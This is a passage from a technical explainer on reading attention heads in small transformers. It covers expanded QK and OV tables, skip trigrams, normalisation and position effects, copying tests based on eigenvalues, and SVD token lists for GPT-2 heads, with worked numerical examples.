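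When the same out token tops the list for many sources, it also helps to subtract the average value from every value and count its effect as a constant term in the logits. The table then contains only what is specific to each source. This works because attention weights add up to 1, so anything that all values have in common reaches the output at full strength wherever the head attends. For example, if every source raised "," by 3, the head would add 3 to "," at every position. Subtracting the column averages of C_QK, however, would change the attention pattern, because they record which source tokens attract attention from everywhere.

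### Comparing one destination with another

After centring, every row of C_QK has an average of 0, but the rows can still have very different scales. Softmax compares the sources for each destination separately, so the queries need not share a common scale. Yet step 5 ranks destinations for a fixed source, which means comparing entries from different queries. Elhage and colleagues mention this as a technical problem and say there is no clearly right way to normalise the entries.

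Suppose "alph" in the example has the query (20, 0, 0), which points in the same direction as the query of "R" but is ten times as long. Four reasonable measures of how strongly each destination attends to " Ralph" then give different results. The last two rows are for a text with one " Ralph" in which every other token gets a score of 0.

| Measure for the source " Ralph" | "R" | "alph" |
|---|---|---|
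| Centred score | 5 | 50 |
| Centred score divided by the row's standard deviation | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Attention in a text of 3 tokens | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| Attention in a text of 2,048 tokens | 0.165 | 1.000 |

The centred score makes "alph" ten times stronger, which in the short text amounts to half a percentage point of attention. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two equal, which is about right for the short text but badly wrong for the long one. It also gives 2.24 to a query of (0.002, 0, 0), whose attention is practically uniform, and is undefined for "the", whose centred row is all zeros. Another option is to apply softmax over the whole vocabulary, as if every token were in the context. That gives "R" a weight of 0.988 on " Ralph" in the six-token example, but the weight would be 0.008 if there were 50,000 tokens and the rest scored 0, even though the head would behave the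 same way on " Ralph", "the", "R" with either vocabulary.

No single number can settle this, because the attention a score produces depends on which other tokens are in the context. A practical check is to compute the full row of scores for each destination near the top of the column, at another 3.2 million multiplications per row, and see where the source ranks and how far it is ahead of the others. If " Ralph" has the highest score in the row for "R", then, apart from the effect of position, "R" will attend to " Ralph" more than to any other token in any text that contains it. A high score for " Ralph" is a much weaker finding if the destination has even higher scores for 5,000 other tokens.

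### Layer normalisation and the length of vectors

Before a head reads a vector, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. All of these operations except the division are fixed, so one can fold them into the neighbouring matrices, as TransformerLens does by default when it loads a model. The division is harder to handle because the standard deviation depends on the vector.

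In the first layer of the 2021 models, the vector is the token's embedding, so its standard deviation depends only on the token. This let Elhage and colleagues apply the whole operation to each column of W_E in advance, without approximation, when they computed their skip trigrams. GPT-2 adds a position vector to the embedding before the first normalisation, so the standard deviation also depends on position and step 1 becomes an approximation.

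Without step 1, the lengths of the embeddings would distort the ranking. If two tokens had embeddings in the same direction, one three times as long as the other, the head would treat them identically after normalisation, but the raw product W_U W_O W_V W_E would give the longer one entries three times as large. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, list this bias towards tokens with long embeddings as one of two drawbacks of picking the top entries of an OV table. Normalisation removes the bias on the source side by giving every embedding length √768, or about 27.7, before the learned weights act on it.

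The second drawback they name is that the top entries may come from just a few source tokens. Step 1 doesn't prevent this, since W_V can still lengthen some vectors far more than others. Saving the top ten entries of each column ensures that every source token appears, and takes about 4 megabytes for a whole table. Elhelo and Geva instead first pick the tokens that the head affects most relative to the length of their embeddings. In GPT-2 XL, the entries this selects hardly overlap with the overall top entries. The average Jaccard similarity (shared entries divided by all entries in either set) is 0.01.

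Unlike a longer embedding, a longer output vector makes a token's logit rise or fall more, so dividing by the vector's length would hide part of what the head does.

A second layer normalisation comes just before W_U, and its division can't be done in advance because σ, the standard deviation of the final residual vector, depends on the rest of the text. An entry of 4 in C_OV therefore changes the logit by about 4/σ. At any one position, σ is the same for all out tokens, so dividing by it doesn't change their order. With σ = 2, the 3.98 in the example would shrink to 1.99, and the odds of "alph" would rise by a factor of 7 instead of 54. The head's own output also affects σ slightly, so the effect isn't exactly proportional to the entry.

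Folding in the learned bias of this last normalisation adds a constant to each out token's logit, and these constants don't appear in C_OV. TransformerLens lists them for GPT-2 Small. They roughly follow how common each token is, ranging from 7.03 for the comma to −3.84 for a few odd tokens that almost never occur. A head would have to add 10.9 to the logit of one of those rare tokens to make up for this difference. The gap between " John" and " Mary" is 1.3, which makes " John" 3.7 times as likely, all else being equal. So the top out token in a column is the one the head promotes most, which is often not the most likely next token.

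### Position

C_QK contains only the part of the score that comes from the tokens themselves. The models of Elhage and colleagues add a position vector p to the normalised embedding x just before W_Q and W_K, so the full score has four terms:

```
(x_i + p_i)ᵀ W_QK (x_j + p_j) = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j + x_iᵀ W_QK p_j + p_iᵀ W_QK x_j + p_iᵀ W_QK p_j
```

Only the first term is an entry of C_QK. The second can raise a destination token's attention score for certain source positions, and the third can raise a destination position's score for certain source tokens. The last depends only on the two positions, so it can make a head attend to a fixed distance regardless of the tokens. The position vectors consist of pairs (cos ωi, sin ωi), points on a circle that move by the angle ω at each step. If W_QK rotates the pair at position i back by ω, its dot product with the pair at position j is cos(ω(i − 1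 − j)), which is largest when j = i − 1, the previous token. Several pairs with different ω add up to a sharp peak there.

Suppose position adds 8 to the score of the previous token in the example. In the sequence " Ralph", "the", "R", the scores from "R" become 6, 8 and 0. Attention to " Ralph" falls from 0.995 to 0.119, and the head adds only 0.48 to "alph". C_QK is unchanged, so " Ralph … R → alph" is still the top entry. If a head mostly follows position, its largest entries may be a poor guide to where it attends. The position-only term is a 2,048 × 2,048 table that one can also compute from the weights. If its entries vary much more within a row than those of C_QK, the head's skip trigrams deserve little confidence.

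Rotary position encoding has no separate term to compare, because it gives each distance between source and destination its own version of C_QK. The table computed without rotation is the version for distance 0, where a token attends to itself.

### Norms and eigenvalues from the factors

To judge whether an entry of 12 is unusually large, we need to know the typical size of the others. We can calculate this from the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. After either centring, the average entry is 0, so the standard deviation of a 50,000 × 50,000 table is its Frobenius norm divided by 50,000.

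If A is the 50,000 × 64 factor and B the 64 × 50,000 factor, then AB is the whole table, while BA is only 64 × 64. Some quantities for AB can be calculated from BA. The trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, is the same for both because Tr(AB) and Tr(BA) add up the same products A_ik B_ki in a different order. The nonzero eigenvalues are also the same. If ABv = λv with λ not 0, multiplying both sides by B gives BA(Bv) = λ(Bv), so Bv is an eigenvector of BA with the same eigenvalue. The 64 eigenvalues of BA therefore include every nonzero eigenvalue of AB.

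The Frobenius norm is different, as a 2 × 2 example shows:

```
A = [1 0]    B = [0 1]    AB = [0 1]    BA = [0 0]
    [0 0]        [0 0]         [0 0]         [0 0]
```

AB and BA both have trace 0 and only zero eigenvalues, but AB has Frobenius norm 1 and BA has norm 0, so the norm of AB can't be computed from BA. It can be computed from the two 64 × 64 matrices AᵀA and BBᵀ, since ‖AB‖² = Tr(AᵀA BBᵀ), which equals 1 here.

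TransformerLens gets the eigenvalues from BA and the norm from the singular values of AB, whose squares add up to ‖AB‖². To find the singular values without forming the table, it first decomposes the thin factors as A = U_a S_a V_aᵀ and B = U_b S_b V_bᵀ. The product is then AB = U_a (S_a V_aᵀ U_b S_b) V_bᵀ, where the matrix in parentheses is 64 × 64. This small matrix has the same singular values as the whole table, because U_a and V_b have orthonormal columns and so don't change lengths.

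Elhage and colleagues made this mistake in their library for low-rank matrices, and it spoiled one diagram in the 2021 paper. The diagram showed how much each second-layer head in a two-layer model reads from the output of each first-layer head. For the keys, the measure was the Frobenius norm of W_Qᵀ W_K W_O W_V divided by the norms of W_QK and W_OV, where W_Q and W_K come from the second-layer head and W_O and W_V from the first-layer head. To save time, the library moved a matrix from one end of the product to the other, which is valid for traces and eigenvalues but not for Frobenius norms, and calculated the norm of W_K W_O W_V W_Qᵀ or of W_V W_Qᵀ W_K W_O.

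The faulty measure gave high values when a second-layer head computed its queries from the same directions that a first-layer head read from. Induction heads do this with a first-layer head that attends to the previous token, so the original diagram showed significant links only to that head. In the corrected diagram, these links are as important as before, but two of the induction heads also read from another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens. The paper had therefore understated how much the model's heads interact.

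## What the largest entries show in one-layer models

Elhage and colleagues chose the source tokens for the tables in the body of their paper because they showed interesting behaviour. They also published separate listings of the largest entries of several models, without any selection. With a context of 2,048 tokens, a source can be up to 2,047 tokens before its destination.

Even in the curated tables, the researchers hand-picked only the source tokens, and an ellipsis marks any top destination or out tokens they skipped. Such a table is good evidence that a head contains the pattern, but not that the pattern is common, because the researchers had about 50,000 source tokens to choose from. They base their claims about frequency on their reading of the full listings, which they summarize with phrases like "very common" rather than counts.

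### Copying

Most heads in these models mainly copy. Attending to a token raises that token's own logit and, to a lesser extent, the logits of similar tokens. In one curated example, which *Differences in Copying Patterns as Depth Varies* also describes, the source token is "perfect" and the top out token is "perfect" itself, followed by "super", "absolute" and "pure". A measure based on eigenvalues classifies 10 of the 12 heads in one model as copying heads, a result that Elhage and colleagues say agrees with their reading of the tables.

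The rise in "super" and "pure" may be interference, which does little harm among near-synonyms. But a writer who has called one thing perfect may also be more likely to call another thing super, in which case the extra entries improve the predictions. We can't tell from the size of the entries which explanation is right.

The QK table limits where the copying happens. The top destinations for "perfect" are "are", "looks", "is" and "provides", all of which an adjective can follow. Pairing these destinations with the top OV outputs for "perfect" gives skip trigrams such as "perfect … looks → perfect" and "perfect … are → super". These heads use both a word's earlier occurrence in the text and rough bigram statistics about which words can follow the current one. A head that copied everywhere would also make "perfect" more likely after "they" or "of", where it would rarely be right.

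Elhage and colleagues call this copying a very primitive form of in-context learning, meaning that the model uses earlier parts of a text to predict later parts better. They also report that in slightly larger models than those in the paper, some heads copy more loosely, taking a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps with pronouns and verb forms. Attending to "she" might then raise the score for "her" more than the score for "she", so it is hard to say exactly which heads count as copying heads.

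### Patterns that depend on the tokenizer

The skip trigram " Ralph … R → alph" exists because tokenizers give frequent strings their own tokens. " Ralph" with a leading space is common enough to get one, but without the space the name is split into "R" and "alph". Elhage and colleagues sometimes found heads that seemed to specialise partly in words tokenized this way.

The general pattern is "ab … a → b", where "ab" is one token. It resembles what induction heads do, which is to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever came after it. When "a" and "b" are separate tokens, an induction head needs a second layer, because in a one-layer model the key and value of "b" come only from the embedding of "b" and contain nothing about the "a" before it. When the tokenizer has merged the two, one embedding covers both, so a single layer is enough.

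The tokenizer also makes some destination tokens especially informative about what comes next. It doesn't merge a backslash with the letters after it, so in LaTeX a token that ends in a backslash comes just before the name of a command. The paper's skip trigram that repeats "lambda" relies on this, since its destination is a dollar sign followed by a backslash. Similarly, an ampersand in HTML starts the code for a special character. If "nbsp", the code for a non-breaking space, has appeared earlier, the model makes it more likely after a token that ends in an ampersand. In both examples, the model copies an earlier token only where it could plausibly come next.

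Because the tokenizer collapses a run of spaces into one token, a single token can also encode how far a line of code is indented. If an earlier line of Python starts with eight spaces and the current one with four, a block of code may have just ended, and "else" is one of the few keywords that fit there. A skip trigram with eight spaces as its source, four spaces as its destination and "else" as its out token can capture this pattern. If every space were a separate token, no single pair of tokens would show the change in indentation.

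Two models with different tokenizers would need different skip trigrams for the same text, so their lists may differ even where their predictions are the same.

Some patterns reflect associations the model learned in training rather than copying. In "Israel … K → nes", the out token continues "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament, which need not have appeared in the text. Elhage and colleagues point out that such entries make sense only to a reader who knows the word, and they suggest typing puzzling ones into a search engine to see its autocomplete suggestions. This is a good way to get ideas, but autocomplete will find some continuation for most strings, including meaningless ones. Counting how often the three tokens occur together in the training text would be a firmer check.

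### Heads that follow position

The one-layer models also tend to have a few heads that attend mainly by relative position. The paper shows one that attends to either the current token or the previous one. C_QK leaves out position, so its largest entries don't reliably show where such a head attends.

The OV table of a positional head is still useful. The token in the previous position gets most of the attention, so its column in C_OV largely determines how the head changes the logits. If the column for "as" has a large entry in the row for "as", the head raises the logit of "as" two places after every "as", whatever word is in between. This helps predict "as well as" and "as soon as". Writing the pattern as the skip trigram "as … well → as" would be misleading, because the gap has a fixed length and the effect doesn't depend on "well".

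### Unwanted skip trigrams

Elhage and colleagues describe a head's effect on a skip trigram as a product of two functions. With a as the source token, b as the destination and c as the out token,

```
f(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b) × f₂(a, c)
```

Here f₁ is the attention weight and f₂ is the entry of C_OV. This is approximate because the weight also depends on the other tokens in the text. No part of the formula involves all three tokens, which causes problems when one source token is useful in two phrases.

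Take a head that is meant to help with both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Suppose it gives "keep" a weight of 0.8 from "in" and 0.6 from "at", and the column for "keep" in C_OV has a 5 for "mind" and a 4 for "bay". The head then adds these amounts to the logits:

| Current token | "mind" | "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| "in" | 0.8 × 5 = 4.0 | 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 |
| "at" | 0.6 × 5 = 3.0 | 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 |

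The head raises "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" along with the real phrases, "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". After "at", it favours "mind" over "bay". Changing the attention weights can't fix this, because each row of the table is the same pair of numbers times a positive weight. Whichever out token has the higher value after "in" also has the higher value after "at".

Elhage and colleagues call such entries bugs. Their published examples are slightly cherry-picked, but they describe these bugs as very common in the full listings. One example links "Lloyd" to "Catherine", probably because of the author Catherine Lloyd Burns. If the tokenizer splits both names after the first letter, a head that learns "Lloyd … L → loyd" and "Lloyd … C → atherine" will also promote "Cloyd" and "Latherine".

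The low rank of the two tables does not cause these errors. If a head had d_head = 50,000, its C_QK and C_OV could contain any numbers at all, but its output for "keep" would still be an attention weight times a column of C_OV, so the table above would look the same. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* explains that the OV circuit has access only to the source token, which is half of the information it would need. A larger head would reduce the interference between unrelated tokens that comes from low rank, but it would have no effect on "keep … in bay".

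A table with an entry for every possible trigram would need 50,000³, or 125 trillion, numbers. Two unrestricted pair tables would need 5 billion, and the thin factors of one real head hold only 12.8 million. Elhage and colleagues think that accepting some bugs is probably a good trade for the model.

### How other parts of the model compensate

The direct path often makes a bug harmless, because it depends on the current token and can keep unlikely continuations unlikely. Suppose that without the head, the model gives "mind" a probability of 0.5% and "bay" 0.001% after "in", but gives "mind" 0.001% and "bay" 0.05% after "at". Suppose also that whenever "keep" has occurred, the head adds 4 to both words' logits in both places, which multiplies their odds against any other token by about 55.

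| Current token | Out token | Without the head | With the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| "in" | "mind" | 0.5% | 21.5% |
| "in" | "bay" | 0.001% | 0.043% |
| "at" | "bay" | 0.05% | 2.7% |
| "at" | "mind" | 0.001% | 0.053% |

The unwanted continuations are far more likely than before but still very rare. Researchers measure a model's errors by its loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In this example, the bug after "in" adds only about 0.0004 to the loss at that position.

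The loss is higher if both out tokens are equally plausible after both destinations in ordinary text. Separating them in the direct path would then worsen predictions for texts without the source token. If the direct path doesn't separate them and the head raises both logits equally, neither token can get more than half of the probability, so the loss is at least ln 2, or 0.69, even if one of the two always comes next.

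A second attention head can remove the error completely. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) describes small one-layer models trained on random tokens in which certain skip trigrams occurred more often than chance. The skip trigrams shared a source but had different destinations and out tokens, so a single head could not represent several of them without errors. When there were more of them than heads, the models spread each one over at least two heads. At first the researchers did not know what algorithm this was. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) reports that two heads are enough for a large number of such skip trigrams, with zero loss. Applied to "keep", the method works like this:

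1. One head always attends from the current token to itself. It adds 4 to "mind" at "in", and 4 to "bay" at "at", whether or not "keep" has occurred.
2. The other head attends to "keep" if it has occurred, and then adds nothing. If "keep" has not occurred, this head attends to the current token and subtracts the same 4.

The two heads' effects cancel unless "keep" is in the text, in which case only the correct token becomes more likely. The split was less neat in trained models, where each head handled some of the skip trigrams. In an ordinary language model, the direct path could also replace the self-attending head, since both depend only on the current token. One head would then be enough for the cancellation.

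In this solution, neither head has a large entry for the source "keep" and the out token "mind", so a search of the largest entries that starts from "keep" would find nothing, although the model implements the skip trigram perfectly. The large entries are in the columns for "in" and "at", where they look like ordinary bigrams, and half of them are negative. Similarly, a large unwanted entry in one head may have no effect on predictions if another head cancels it. The May update therefore advises caution about studying a single head in isolation.

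Giving each skip trigram its own head would also avoid the errors, because a head that contained only "keep … in → mind" could not mix it with other skip trigrams. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tried to rewrite existing attention layers in roughly this way. They trained a layer with many heads to imitate a language model's attention layer, with a penalty that favoured putting independent skip trigrams into separate heads whose QK and OV matrices both have rank 1. Some of the heads implemented specific skip trigrams, but the results were always somewhat messy, and the team moved on to simpler experiments.

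### What counts as a bug, and what it costs

Whether an entry is a bug depends on the text. "Keep … in → bay" might fit the instructions for a loading dock, as in "keep the van in bay four", even though it looks wrong on its own. A reader who doesn't know that QCanvas is a class in the Qt software library might also mistake "Canvas" after "Q" for an error. Readers can't tell intended entries from unintended ones using the tables alone, because the head implements both in the same way.

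One could replace some of the guesswork by counting how often "bay" follows "in" in a large sample of the training text, both when "keep" has occurred in the previous 2,048 tokens and when it hasn't. If "bay" is no more frequent when "keep" has occurred, the entry is unwanted for that kind of text, though it might still be useful for another.

Elhage and colleagues asked how much the bugs increase the loss but did not answer the question, and no one appears to have published a measurement. One could measure this by running a one-layer model on ordinary text, removing a head's contribution to the out tokens that are unwanted according to the counts, and comparing the loss before and after. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* includes the related question of whether a one-layer model with an MLP layer fixes the bugs of an attention-only model. It plausibly could, because an MLP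 layer after the heads receives the current token's embedding and the heads' output together, so its nonlinear function can respond to "keep" and "in" as a combination.

The skip-trigram patterns described above rest mostly on one research group's reading of its own models. No other group appears to have published full listings of the largest entries for another one-layer language model. The closest report is a comment by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). He writes that Redwood had catalogued skip-trigram heads, among other kinds, in two-layer attention-only models, but he mentions them only in passing, and the measurements he reports concern induction heads.

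### In what sense the model is understood

Elhage and colleagues say they understand one-layer attention-only models in the way one can understand a giant linear regression or a large database. Each coefficient in a regression tells us how much the prediction changes with one input. Similarly, each entry in the expanded matrices tells us how particular tokens affect an attention score or a logit. In the paper's words, "There's no longer any algorithmic mystery." This claim assumes that skip trigrams describe the model well, which other researchers dispute because tokens compete for attention.

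The expanded model is too large for anyone to keep in mind, and the researchers did not mean to suggest otherwise. A model with 12 heads has 24 expanded tables plus the direct path, which together have 62.5 billion entries. Reading them at one entry per second would take almost 2,000 years. The model has only about 79 million parameters, so expanding it makes it about 800 times larger. The paper compares the model to a compressed version of the Chinese room, the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Expanding the matrices recovers the rules, but the paper describes the result as "a giant pile of cards".

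Correlated inputs make these entries hard to interpret, as they do regression coefficients. When two inputs usually occur together, a regression can give the weight to either one or split it between them, with nearly the same predictions. If "Israel" and "Jerusalem" tend to appear in the same texts, the entry that promotes "nes" after "K" could be in either token's column. Heads can substitute for each other in the same way, and Elhage and colleagues note that a head might have a weight of zero only because another head already has the same effect. A small entry is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a pattern.

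## Summarising a whole matrix with eigenvalues and singular vectors

A list of the 100 largest entries covers one entry in 25 million of an expanded OV matrix. Saving the top ten entries of every column raises this to one in 5,000, which still tells us little about what the head does with most pairs of tokens. Elhage and colleagues expected some matrix decomposition to summarise the expanded matrices better than a list of the largest entries, but did not feel they had found the right one. Their paper used eigenvalues to check whether each head copies. Later work has mostly used the singular value decomposition (SVD), which also shows which tokens are involved.

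### Eigenvalues as a test for copying

C_OV maps a vector with one number per source token to a vector with one number per out token. Both vectors use the same vocabulary, so we can compare them. A vector v is an eigenvector of C_OV with eigenvalue λ if C_OV v = λv. If λ is a positive real number, the mixture of tokens in v raises the logits of that same mixture.

Here is an example with four tokens, where columns are sources and rows are out tokens:

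```
        cat   dog   cats  dogs
cat      1     1    −1    −1
dog      1     1    −1    −1
cats    −1    −1     1     1
dogs    −1    −1     1     1
```

Multiplying this table by (1, 1, −1, −1) gives (4, 4, −4, −4), so one eigenvalue is 4, and the other three are 0. Attending to "cats" raises "cats" and "dogs" and lowers the two singular forms, so the head copies whether a noun is singular or plural, but not which noun it is. Elhage and colleagues describe eigenvectors with mixed signs as two sets of tokens, such as male and female words, in which each token promotes its own set and suppresses the other.

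Eigenvalues can also be negative or complex. Suppose a head raises "Tuesday" when it attends to "Monday", "Wednesday" when it attends to "Tuesday", and so on round the week. Applying the table seven times returns every day to itself, and the eigenvalues are the seven complex numbers whose seventh power is 1. They add up to 0 because the sum of the eigenvalues always equals the sum of the diagonal entries, and here no day raises its own logit.

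We can condense the eigenvalues into one number, the positivity ratio:

```
Σ λ_i / Σ |λ_i|
```

The complex eigenvalues of a real matrix come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel, so the ratio is a real number between −1 and 1. It is 1 if every nonzero eigenvalue is positive. For the eigenvalues 6, 3, −1, 1 + 2i and 1 − 2i, it is 10/14.5, or 0.69. Zero eigenvalues don't affect the ratio, so the 64 eigenvalues from the factored form are enough.

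A head with random weights should score close to 0. If the 64 × 64 matrix that supplies the eigenvalues had independent Gaussian entries, the ratio would typically differ from 0 by only about 0.02. Elhage and colleagues found that OV tables with randomly initialised weights have eigenvalues much like those of a Gaussian matrix, with as many positive as negative ones and many complex ones. After training, many heads had mostly positive eigenvalues. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model count as copying heads, a result that chance does not plausibly explain.

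The eigenvalues of the 768 × 768 matrix W_OV have a related meaning, but for directions in the residual stream instead of tokens. An eigenvector of W_OV is a direction that the head moves from source to destination, scaled by its eigenvalue. If a head attends fully to the current token and has an eigenvalue of −1, it adds the negative of whatever the stream contains in that direction, which erases it. Elhage and colleagues saw some heads with large negative eigenvalues that attend mainly to the current token, and suggest that these heads may clear space in the stream for later layers.

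### Where tests for copying disagree

A copying matrix must have positive eigenvalues, but a matrix with positive eigenvalues need not copy every token. Consider a vocabulary of two tokens and the table

```
[−1  −2]
[ 6   6]
```

The table's eigenvalues are 2 and 3, so its positivity ratio is 1. Yet attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1 and raises the other token's by 6. This happens because the eigenvectors, (2, −3) and (1, −2), are only 7 degrees apart, so writing the first token as a combination of them takes large amounts that nearly cancel: (1, 0) = 2 × (2, −3) − 3 × (1, −2). The table doubles the first part and triples the second, which gives 4 × (2, −3) − 9 × (1, −2) = (−1, 6). The token's own entry is now negative, although both parts grew.

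Centring doesn't change the conclusion. Subtracting each column's average gives the columns (−3.5, 3.5) and (−4, 4), and the eigenvalues are 0 and 0.5. Most of what remains is a constant bias towards the second token, whichever token the head attends to. If we also subtract the average column, (−3.75, 3.75), and count it as a constant term, the table has 0.25 on the diagonal and −0.25 elsewhere. The head therefore copies, but very weakly compared with its constant bias. Even after both subtractions, a table for three or more tokens can have only positive nonzero eigenvalues and still lower some token's own logit.

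Centring matters for a head that raises every logit by the same amount. Its uncentred table has one positive eigenvalue and so a ratio of 1, the same ratio as a perfect copying head, but after centring the table is all zeros.

Elhage and colleagues tried two other tests. The first uses the diagonal of C_OV, which contains each token's effect on its own logit, and they found that these entries are strongly skewed towards positive values. The second measures how often a source token's own logit is the one it raises most, or at least among the top k. Setting k above 1 allows for variants of the same word with different capitalisation or a leading space. The diagonal takes much less computation, because it needs only one dot product per token, whereas the top-k test needs every column in full.

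The tests can disagree in either direction, as these invented heads show:

| Head | Positivity ratio | Sources that raise their own logit | Sources whose own logit rises most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each token raises only itself | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Singular and plural nouns, as above | 1 | 100% | tied with the other noun |
| [[−1, −2], [6, 6]] | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| [[1, 10], [−10, 1]] | 0.10 | 100% | 50% |
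| Each weekday raises the next | 0 | 0% | 0% |

In the fourth head, both tokens raise themselves by 1, but the second token raises the first by 10, so its main effect is not copying. The diagonal test misses this, but the ratio detects it. In the third head, the diagonal test detects what the ratio misses.

Elhage and colleagues kept the eigenvalue measure because it agreed with the other tests, but they warned that none of the tests fully captures what it means for copying to be a head's main behaviour. All of the tests also give rare and common tokens equal weight. A head that copies thousands of surnames but does something else with the few hundred most common words could still pass each test, even if it rarely copies in running text.

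### Splitting a table into rank-one pieces

Eigenvalues are not very informative about a head that associates different words, such as one that raises the logit of "nes" after attending to "Israel". The SVD works for any table because it doesn't compare inputs with outputs.

The mixture z₁ is the one that gives the longest vector of logits among all mixtures of source tokens whose squared coefficients add up to 1. The length of C_OV z₁ is the first singular value, σ₁, and its direction is a unit vector of logits, y₁. The next step searches only mixtures perpendicular to z₁ and gives z₂, σ₂ and y₂, and so on. After at most 64 steps, every remaining mixture gives zero, because the table has rank at most 64. The output directions y₁, y₂, … are also perpendicular to one another.

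Any one-hot vector t is a sum of its components along these mixtures, plus a remainder that the table sends to zero. The component along z_k has size z_k · t, and the table turns it into σ_k y_k times that size. Adding up the components gives

```
C_OV = Σ_k σ_k y_k z_kᵀ
entry for source a and out token c = Σ_k σ_k y_k[c] z_k[a]
```

Each term is a rank-one matrix. Its source vector z_k has a number for every source token and its output vector y_k has a number for every out token, so sorting each vector gives a list of words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one term has σ = 40, that its source list starts with "flour" at 0.4, "sugar" at 0.3 and "butter" at 0.2, and that its output list starts with "oven" at 0.3 and "cup" at 0.2. These three source words and two output words pair up into six entries, and the term adds σ times the two words' numbers to each one. It adds 40 × 0.4 × 0.3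 = 4.8 to the entry for "flour" and "oven", and 40 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.6 to the entry for "butter" and "cup".

The same decomposition of C_QK gives pieces that each have a list of destination tokens and a list of source tokens. If one of these has "the" and "a" as destinations and the same three ingredients as sources, the two pieces together give 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 skip trigrams, including "flour … the → oven" and "butter … a → cup". With ten words in each list, 30 words would describe 1,000 skip trigrams. However, the two decompositions are calculated separately, so the source list of a QK piece need not match that of an OV piece. The family of skip trigrams includes only the sources near the top of both lists.

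Within a single piece, the proportions are also the same for every ingredient. All three ingredients promote "oven" and "cup" in the ratio 3 to 2. If "sugar" promotes "cup" more than this in the full table, the difference has to come from another piece, and the first piece's list is misleading about "sugar". A skip trigram suggested by the lists is easy to check against its actual entry in the table, which is one dot product of length 64.

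### Signs, near-ties and the choice of matrix

Changing the signs of both y_k and z_k leaves their product unchanged, so which end of a list is positive is arbitrary and may differ between programs. Either way, sources at the positive end raise out tokens at the positive end and lower those at the negative end, and sources at the negative end do the reverse. One piece can therefore contain two families. If "flame" and "burn" were at the positive ends of their lists and "ice" and "freeze" at the negative ends, "flame" would promote "burn" and "ice" would promote "freeze". Printing only the positive ends would miss the second pair.

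The individual lists are also unreliable if two singular values are close. If the values are equal, we can rotate the two source vectors in the plane they span and rotate the output vectors by the same angle without changing the sum of the two pieces. If they are nearly equal, a tiny change in the weights can rotate the vectors substantially. For example, if a 2 × 2 table has 5 and 4.9 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, changing the two zeros to 0.05 turns the singular vectors by 22.5 degrees. If the diagonal entries are 5 and 2, the same change turns them by about 1 degree. Only the plane is well defined for a close pair, so a theme that seems spread over two neighbouring pieces may be one pattern that the calculation has divided arbitrarily.

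Most published work decomposes W_OV rather than C_OV. Each piece of W_OV has a direction the head reads from the residual stream and a direction it writes to. Multiplying the write direction by W_U gives a list of out tokens, and the dot products of the read direction with the token embeddings give a list of source tokens. The resulting pieces still add up exactly to C_OV, but their order of strength can change because W_U and W_E stretch some directions more than others. Suppose two pieces have singular values of 5 and 3, W_E gives both source-token lists a length of 20, and W_U gives the out-token lists lengths of 10 and 30. Their strengths in C_OV are then 5 × 20 × 10 = 1,000 and 3 × 20 × 30 = 1,800, so the second piece is now stronger than the first. The out-token lists may also no longer be perpendicular.

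For a one-layer model, the SVD of C_OV is the more natural choice because the head's inputs are token embeddings. In deeper layers, the residual stream also contains the outputs of earlier layers. Using W_OV requires no assumption about what the head receives, but its singular values measure strength in a space where no one knows which directions matter most.

### Token lists from GPT-2's heads

In 2022, researchers took the singular value decomposition of W_OV for each head in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. They passed the write directions through the unembedding to get a list of tokens for each direction. In the later layers, many of these lists had an obvious theme. One head in layer 22 had separate lists for writing, recordings, newspapers and social media, and another had lists about places and countries. The first singular vector often gave only very common or very rare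 words. Other heads gave lists of punctuation or nothing recognisable, and the method never worked on QK matrices. One suggested reason is that QK matrices often deal with grammar and order, which lists of similar words would not reveal.

These descriptions of attention heads rest on examples, while the careful counts were for MLP layers. For one count, the researchers spent about six hours checking 960 directions by hand, 40 for each layer's input matrix. They called a direction readable if about 70–80% of its top tokens shared a theme, and found that readability rose with depth. They also had GPT-3 label the first 30 directions of each MLP matrix in three sizes of GPT-2, with a second prompt to check its answers. Its labels put the readable share at about 40–50% in early layers and 80–90% in late ones. However, GPT-3 tended to invent themes for meaningless lists, and the second prompt only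 partly corrected for this. The hand count found directions in the middle of the range most readable, but GPT-3's labels showed no such pattern.

As a rough baseline, random Gaussian matrices gave lists with no visible theme. This amounts to testing random directions in the residual stream, so the unembedding alone is unlikely to create the themes. The test doesn't show whether singular vectors are better than other directions that the same head writes to. A stricter baseline would mix the head's 64 write directions at random and have someone label the results without knowing which lists were which. Readers of the work also pointed out that an SVD of a table of word counts per document gives readable themes too. Many decompositions group words that occur together, so a readable list is weak evidence about how the model processes text.

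The researchers tested one head in layer 22 by deleting one piece of it at a time and giving the model a prompt that should be completed with "fire". The log-probability of "fire" fell much more when they deleted the piece about fire than when they deleted other pieces, and it rose when they deleted the piece about ice. This supports the labels of those two pieces. But deleting one piece rarely changed what the model predicted, apparently because several layers do similar work.

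### Which directions a task uses

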